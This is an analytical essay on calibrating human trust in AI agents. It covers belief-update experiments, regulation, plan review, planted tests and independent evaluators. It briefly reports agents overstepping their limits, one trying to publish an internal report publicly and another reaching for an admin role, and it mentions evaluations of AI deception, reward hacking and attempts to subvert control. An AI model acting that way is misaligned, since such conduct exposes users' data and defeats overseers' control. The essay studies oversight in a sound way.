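The most useful recent work is *The Belief Update Gate* (Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju, 2026), which reanalysed an experiment in which 240 people each did 30 tasks with help from an AI system. The tasks involved grammar, travel planning and questions about images. After each task, participants learned whether the AI had been right and reported, from 0 to 100, how likely they thought it was to be right in future.

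On average, people seemed to learn too slowly, changing their reports about half as much as a rational benchmark would. But this average includes the 67% of tasks after which people didn't change their report at all. They were more likely to change it the further a result was from what they expected, and when they did, the changes were close to the benchmark on average (a slope of 0.95, where 1 would be a perfect match). Biswas and colleagues therefore propose modelling belief in two steps, first whether a report changes, then how far and in which direction.

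This separates inertia from learning better than a single equation does, but only in what people report. If Ruth's confidence fell from 91.2 to 90.6 and she left the slider at 90, the data would show no change. The researchers acknowledge that the figure of 0.95 is also inflated, because it leaves out every case in which the report did not change.

Some participants never changed their reports in all 30 tasks. Their feedback had been about as surprising as everyone else's, and their first estimates were no worse, but by the end they were off by 30 percentage points on average, compared with 21 for the others. They seem to have been unresponsive to feedback from the first task, so repeated use can't have caused it. Across all participants, reports changed slightly less often after the first three of the ten tasks in each set (about 31% of the time instead of 37%), but the same would happen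 if people's estimates were settling down for good reasons.

The two-step model has no separate term for feeling. It also has no rule for checking, because everyone in the experiment learned the result of every task without having to look for it.

### Two users who stop on the same day

An invented example shows how little information behaviour alone could provide for these models. One user trusts an agent purely on evidence, so after *n* runs without a fault, their trust is (*n* + 1)/(*n* + 2), the estimate used earlier. The other trusts by feeling, starting at 0.5 and closing 20% of the remaining gap to 1 after each uneventful run. Both check everything until their trust reaches 0.9, then stop. Later, each hears about one failure from a client.

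| | Evidence user | Feeling user |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Before any runs | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| After 2 clean runs | 0.75 | 0.68 |
| After 4 clean runs | 0.83 | 0.80 |
| After 6 clean runs | 0.88 | 0.87 |
| After 8 clean runs | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| After one noticed failure | 0.82 | 0.91 |

Both users stop checking after the eighth run, and the company's log would be the same for both up to that point. The failure then lowers the feeling user's trust by only 1%, which leaves it above 0.9, so they carry on without checking. The evidence user starts checking again and needs nine more clean runs to get back to 0.9.

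The difference grows if the failure comes later. Suppose each user approves 12 more emails unread before the client calls. The evidence user has still checked only eight, so their trust again falls from 0.90 to 0.82. The feeling user has now had 20 uneventful runs, and their trust has risen to 0.99. They would have to hear about ten failures in a row before their trust fell below 0.9. This difference would not be visible before the failure, because both users would be approving everything.

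Even from someone's response to a failure, researchers can't tell what that person's trust is based on unless they also know what evidence the person had. If the feeling user lost 10% of their trust instead of 1%, they too would fall to 0.82 and start checking again. Someone with good evidence can also respond very little. A user with reliable records of 99 earlier runs, about eight of them bad, would start at roughly 0.92, and one more failure would lower their trust by exactly 1%. Their trust would be much better grounded than that of either user in the table, but after the failure it would look just like the feeling user's.

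Both users follow rules from the 18 that Biswas and colleagues compared. The evidence user is a standard Bayesian whose starting belief has the weight of two observations. The feeling user follows what they call a good/bad-news rule, which lets people learn at different speeds from successes and failures. To test whether they could tell such rules apart, the researchers simulated people who followed a known rule for ten tasks, then tried to identify the rule. They succeeded 40% of the time for the good/bad-news rule, 60% for people who never changed their belief, and between 4% and 16% for four of the other rules. They had a report of each simulated person's belief after every task, which Ruth's company doesn't have.

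### What stands in the way

Once people stop checking an agent's work, they stop producing the data that a model needs. Three thousand unopened approvals fit a trust level of 0.91 almost as well as one of 0.99. Researchers could plant failures and record what happens, as Anthropic did with its dangerous commands, but catching a planted error, such as a false invoice, may change the trust that the researchers want to measure. To avoid this, they would need to test many similar people, each after a different length of use, and assume that those tested late had once been like those tested early.

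The feeling part of trust is hard to measure. Many quantitative models begin with yes-or-no decisions to trust or with ratings on a single scale, according to *Individual Differences in Attributes of Trust in Automation*, and neither separates judgement from feeling. Questionnaires with a scale for each only partly solve this problem. With the overlap Shang and colleagues found between cognitive and affective trust, researchers would need about two and a half times as many participants to estimate each one's separate effect as they would if the two were unrelated.

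The experiments behind these models are also too short. Lee and Moray's participants worked over three days, those in the card game for part of one day, and those with the drones for about an hour. Extending a model fitted to an hour of use to three months requires assuming that nothing new happens after the first hour.

Over three months, the agent may well change too. A model of trust could allow for this by giving old evidence less weight, but how much less depends on what changed. An update to the tone of the agent's emails gives Ruth no reason to discount her record of its payments, but a new invoice-reading model might make most of that record irrelevant. Users rarely know what changed. Researchers outside the company may not know either, so if Ruth's trust stays the same after an update, they may be unable to tell whether it should have changed.

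People also differ too much for one average curve to describe them all. Guo and Yang found that most of their participants adjusted their trust roughly as the model predicted, but some swung up and down and others hardly trusted the drones. In the reanalysis by Biswas and colleagues, a flat line fitted best in 36% of the sets of ten tasks that they could classify, and the good/bad-news rule in 26%. An average can therefore fail to describe anyone. If half of a company's customers were like the evidence user and half like the feeling user, average trust after a failure would be 0.86. The company might conclude that its customers were moderately responsive, when half had gone back to checking and the other half hadn't changed their behavior.

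The last obstacle would remain even with more data, because rational grounding is a standard for judging trust, not a quantity in someone's head. A model can represent how confident Ruth is, how safe she feels and how often she checks. To determine whether her trust is grounded, it would also have to represent her evidence and how much trust it supports. Suppose she reads a notice that a new AI model now handles payments, and thinks no more about it. Her confidence, feelings and checking don't change, but her trust is less well grounded because she now has a reason for doubt that hasn't affected it.

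Choosing the standard also requires judgement. A researcher has to decide how much good emails count as evidence about payments, and whether other caterers' experience should count for Ruth. Two researchers could agree on everything she thinks and does but disagree about whether she has lost anything. Grounding is still a meaningful idea, just as it is meaningful to call an exam answer correct even when markers disagree. But anyone modelling grounding would have to state their standard openly, so that people could dispute it separately from the psychology.

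### Whether a rough model is enough

Designers could argue that a model that predicts trust fairly well might be enough to build a better agent, even if it doesn't explain that trust. *A Predictive Model of Human Trust Evolution Over Time in AI-based Recommendations* reports a decision tree that accounts for about 70% of the variation in trust without describing how people think. Alzahrani and colleagues likewise want to estimate trust in real time so that robots can adapt to it.

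For some purposes the reply is right. An agent could count how many payments Ruth has opened since its last update and compare that with how many she should have opened, given the sums at stake. This takes a record of her checking and a rule for how much checking is enough, but no theory of her feelings. If the count is too low, she has reason to open some invoices, whether she stopped because of tiredness, habit or a feeling of security.

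A rough model is less useful when the right response depends on why someone trusts the agent. A summary of the agent's recent errors might prompt the evidence user to check again, but the feeling user could read the same summary and carry on as before. Current models would have trouble distinguishing these two users, because their trust levels after the failure differ by 0.09, barely more than the typical error of 0.07 in Guo and Yang's predictions.

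Mistaking one kind of user for the other could also do harm. Guo and Yang suggest that a home robot that detects an unexpected fall in its owner's trust could use strategies to regain it. The evidence user's trust falls to 0.82 because the agent failed. If the agent won that trust back with a warm apology, the user might stop checking nine runs too soon, and the model would record a successful repair.

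## What rules and design can do when trust outruns evidence

Feeling safe with an agent can be harmless. Ruth feels safe with the system that pays her rent, and she would gain nothing by worrying about it. Feeling-based trust becomes a problem when it would persist despite evidence that ought to end it, and when a mistake would do enough harm to make checking worthwhile. Ruth's feeling of safety is not a problem when only a $50 email is at stake.

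### Trust that is right by luck

In *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants*, Gabriel and colleagues divide a user's trust into two parts. Competence trust is trust that the assistant can do what it is supposed to do. Alignment trust is trust that the assistant and its developers have the right motives and commitments towards the user. An assistant can deserve one without the other. In one of their examples, a user thinks of an assistant as a friend who books holidays to suit them, but its designers have made it favour airlines and hotels that paid for access. The assistant may be excellent at booking holidays, but it does not deserve the user's alignment trust.

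Ruth's neighbour, who installed his agent because he liked the character on the screen, is a hard case for this account. If his agent is reliable and the company has no hidden deals with suppliers, his trust is well calibrated in both respects, which is mostly how Gabriel and colleagues describe the goal. But they also say that someone is trustworthy when we have good reasons to trust them. The neighbour has no such reasons, so his trust is not justified even though it is well calibrated.

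His money is safe today because his trust matches the agent's reliability. He has no reasons for that trust, which makes no difference now, but only reasons would protect his money if the agent changed.

Telling users to be more careful would probably achieve little. Gabriel and colleagues point out that users can't easily tell what an assistant optimises for or which safety checks its developers have run. They therefore want action from the people who design assistants, the companies that sell them and outside bodies that can hold those companies to account.

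### The duty to stay aware

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act, on human oversight of high-risk AI systems, directly addresses excessive trust. Suppliers must provide these systems in a way that enables the people overseeing them "to remain aware of the possible tendency of automatically relying or over-relying" on their output, which the Act calls automation bias. Overseers must also be able to understand the system's limits, override its output and stop it.

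The article would not cover most of what Ruth's agent does, such as paying the fishmonger. High-risk uses include analysing CVs, marking school exams and assessing loan applications, according to Euronews' *European Commission delays full implementation of AI Act to 2027* (2025). If Ruth ran her business in the EU and had the agent rank applicants for a kitchen job, that use would probably count as high-risk.

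The article also does not apply yet. Kennedys' *The 2025 European Commission EU digital omnibus package* lists human oversight among the duties that the European Commission proposed to postpone, and the EU has since adopted the delay. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) reports that the start date for the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, which include hiring, moved from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. The Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* gives August 2028 for systems under Annex I, which covers regulated products.

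A short training course could teach people that they tend to over-rely on AI, so requiring that awareness is realistic. Counting on it as a safeguard is much less realistic, because people may not apply it to the decision in front of them, just as someone can accept that their memory is unreliable and still never question their memory of a particular appointment.

Prompts that make people stop and think have a mixed record. De Jong describes work on "cognitive forcing", which makes people reason for themselves before they accept an AI system's answer. It reduced over-reliance on average, but mostly among people who enjoy thinking hard. In another study, people engaged with it when they felt able to work out the answer and otherwise followed the AI, so it protects people least when they are least able to spot a mistake.

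De Jong also warns that such prompts may lose their effect as people learn to answer them without thinking. Employers who measure speed have little reason to keep them, and a rival product without them will feel quicker. Few studies run beyond a single session, so nobody knows how aware an overseer would still be in the third month of use.

Article 14 has a stricter rule for systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other biometric data. With some exceptions, two people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it. Because the rule requires an action, people can follow it however confident they feel, but its effectiveness still depends on how carefully they look. If each reviewer caught 13.6% of errors, as Anthropic's testers did with dangerous commands, and their misses were independent, two together would catch only about 25%.

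### Reviewing plans instead of single actions

An agent can make better use of people's limited attention by asking for it less often. Instead of approving 25 payments one at a time, Ruth could approve a plan on Monday that lists the week's suppliers and amounts. At three minutes each, the separate checks would take her 75 minutes, while the plan might take ten. She would also see things in the plan that she couldn't see in a single request, such as two payments to the same farm.

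The main evidence for having people review plans is that Claude Code users reject plans far more often than single commands, though many of those rejections may be matters of taste. Nobody has shown that people catch more of the dangerous mistakes by reading plans.

A careful person can also approve a sound plan that an agent then carries out in a harmful way. Anthropic describes an agent that was supposed to upload a report to an internal drive. When the upload failed, the agent tried to publish the report on a public code-sharing site instead. Another agent was supposed to set up read-only access to billing data but tried to use a role with full administrative control.

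Plan review therefore needs to be paired with a check on the agent's actions. In these cases an automated check stopped the agent. Anthropic's experiment with planted commands suggests that a person clicking through prompts would add little to such a check. The automated check missed 116 of the 1,053 dangerous commands, and the testers caught only six of those 116.

Data from real use also favor the automated check, but less clearly. Among sessions that Anthropic's safety systems flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained a serious harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of those with the automated check. However, users chose their own settings, so the two groups may have been doing different work, and an AI model graded the harm. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

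The plan Ruth approves could also set limits. The payment software could block any payment whose payee or amount wasn't on Monday's list and send it back to her as a new request. These requests would be rare and look different from the plan, which should help reduce habituation. A forged invoice that was already on the list would still get through.

### Planted tests

Ruth never finds out about the mistakes she misses, so she can't tell how good her checking is. The company could occasionally show her a false invoice, block the payment if she approved it, and tell her what she had missed. Airports similarly insert fake images of weapons into the X-ray scans that security staff examine.

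A few tests would be enough to expose serious inattention. In five tests, someone who catches 80% of false invoices would miss three or more about 6% of the time, while someone who catches as few as Anthropic's testers did would miss that many 98% of the time.

Ruth could also use the result to calculate how much evidence her record provides, which general advice about automation bias wouldn't let her do. If she catches 13.6% of faults, rather than the 80% she has assumed, her 300 clean-looking payments are equivalent to about 41 perfect checks, not 240. Her estimate of the agent's failure rate should then rise from roughly 1 in 240 to 1 in 43, although the agent hasn't changed.

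Anthropic's experiment shows that a company can measure misses this way. Anthropic doesn't report telling the testers how they did, so the experiment can't tell us whether people improve when they learn about their misses. Ruth might read carefully for a week and then become less careful again. She might also learn to spot the tests, especially if the false invoices all looked clumsy in the same way.

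A more basic problem is that companies can plant only the kinds of error they have thought of. Ruth could catch every false invoice and still miss a subtler fault, such as an agent that gradually favours one supplier. A good score might make her feel safer than she should. Frequent tests could also lead her to check too much. If real faults occur once in 5,000 payments and planted ones once in 50, she may read every invoice to protect her score, even though almost none of that reading is worth the time.

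A company that tests customers with fake invoices could reasonably start with large payments, where a careful check is worthwhile anyway, and ask customers' permission first. Sending fake invoices without warning would give customers a good reason to distrust the company.

### Saying when experience is out of date

After an update, the company could notify Ruth that a new model has handled payments since Tuesday and that she has not opened any of them. This would give her the information she needs to reassess her trust.

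Updates can also give an agent new abilities. Gabriel and colleagues warn that someone who knows an older version may underestimate what the new one can do, such as starting a payment or imitating the user's voice on a phone call. Ruth might then be relying on the agent for things she never agreed to.

The evidence that such notices would work is indirect. The logistics planners responded to changes in their AI system, but they noticed those changes in their own work. Ruth could easily disregard a notice on her phone. The notice would probably work better if the software also changed what she had to do, for example by making her open the first ten payments after an update.

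Frequent updates are a harder problem. Suppose the model changes every month, and Ruth checks 100 payments between updates. If each change halves the value of her existing record, that record can never be worth more than 200 clean payments. She needs about 2,000 before she can stop checking $5,000 payments, which would require each update to preserve at least 95% of the record's value.

If a notice said only that the agent had changed, Ruth wouldn't know when she could stop checking its work, and she would soon ignore the notice. A useful notice would also tell her how much of her experience with the old version still applies, and to which tasks. Someone would have to test the new version to find that out, and Ruth can't do that herself.

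### Relying on someone else's checking

An independent evaluator could do that testing. If an agent makes one disastrous payment in 1,000, Ruth will probably see none in 300. An evaluator who ran 5,000 realistic test payments would have a better than 99% chance of seeing at least one. Ruth's trust could then be well grounded without her reading anything, provided she would hear about a bad result and act on it.

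In autumn 2026, the two largest American AI companies began letting evaluators work inside them. Anthropic announced on 15 October that it had started giving employee-like access to a team from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models (*An update on independent evaluators*, 2026). The team has six people, and Anthropic can't veto what they publish (Boero, *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*, 2026). But it can require them to redact some sensitive findings (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools*, 2026).

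OpenAI followed on 16 November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which names METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire as its assessors. Their tasks are narrower. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six who will spend four months investigating whether models try to subvert the methods used to control them. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of how well OpenAI's own tests capture deception, manipulation and reward hacking (gaming a task's scoring).

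Evaluators who work inside a company can see problems that a test of the finished product would miss. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that some of the worst risks arise while a company uses a model internally, before release, and that others depend on the company's procedures as much as on the model.

METR's first reports suggest that its access has some value. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risks from the company's July models were low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's own early-warning threshold. An evaluator that only wanted to please Anthropic would probably not have published the second judgment.

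A reader can't fully check METR's reasoning, however. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, to avoid helping other AI developers. METR could state its main conclusions freely and say that redactions had occurred. That is much better than disclosing nothing, but readers still have to trust METR about the evidence they can't see.

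Critics doubt that they should. SE Gyges argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (2026) that METR has too few staff and is too close to Anthropic socially, and that Anthropic can take away any authority it has. The article appeared in September, before Anthropic announced the terms, but its last objection still applies. A company can end a voluntary arrangement, while a bank can't dismiss its government supervisors. Anthropic also acknowledges in *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) that there is no settled system for funding independent evaluation, and no standard for what evaluators should see or how they should report it.

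OpenAI's terms have drawn a different complaint. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, promised "employee level" access, but NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) found the pilot much more restrictive. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of assessors but agrees that the pilot falls short of the promise. OpenAI has at least agreed that Apollo Research, one of the assessors, may publicly explain the limits on its work.

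None of these evaluators has set out to measure how often an agent pays the wrong supplier, which is the main limitation for Ruth. Their work bears more on alignment trust, since an agent that deceives its developers might also deceive her. It provides almost no evidence about the agent's competence at her tasks. If she saw the words "independently evaluated" and approved Saturday's payments more readily, she would be treating evidence about alignment as evidence about competence.

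Evaluations also go out of date. METR published its review of the July models in November, when a customer's agent could already have been running on a newer model. To support Ruth's trust, an evaluator would have to publish error rates for common tasks and repeat the tests whenever the model changed. Those results would help most users decide what to check more than tests for catastrophic risks would.

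### Limiting warmth

Designers could also try to prevent trust from outrunning the evidence by making agents less warm and personal. The case for this is strongest when warmth replaces competence as the basis for trust, as it seemed to with the attentive robotic dog. Gabriel and colleagues recommend that developers never deliberately create emotional dependence, for example by having an assistant tell users that it missed them. They suggest that developers learn from therapists, whose professional norms combine friendliness with emotional distance, and be stricter when users are children or lonely.

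Removing the emojis might not achieve much, because agreement can build trust as well. *Effects of Personality- and Opinion-Alignment in Human-AI Interaction* (2025) found that matching an AI system's opinions to the user's had substantially stronger effects than matching its personality. The paper also cites evidence that people trust agents more when the agents' values seem similar to their own. An agent that always agreed with Ruth about difficult clients could win her confidence even if it wrote plainly, so limiting warmth but not agreement would mostly change how the product looked.

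There are good reasons not to limit agents' warmth too much. Many people like a friendly agent, and some want one mainly for companionship. When Replika's developer withdrew some features of the AI companion app in 2023, one user objected that the companions met specific emotional needs. Warmth can also help people do a task well. Gabriel and colleagues give the example of a friendly AI tutor that makes a child more willing to practise calculus without misleading the child about the tutor's abilities.

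Personalisation is even harder to limit, because it relies on the memory that makes the agent useful. A designer could have the agent use details it remembers, such as the bride's walnut allergy, without mentioning them, but Ruth might then miss the chance to correct a detail it had got wrong.

A narrower limit would keep the agent friendly in conversation but make its requests for approval plain. The payment screen would show the payee, the amount and anything unusual, with no character or cheerful message. Ruth's good feeling might still carry over from the conversation, and planted invoices would be one way to test this. If she caught as many with the fuzzy character on the screen as without it, there would be little reason to remove it.
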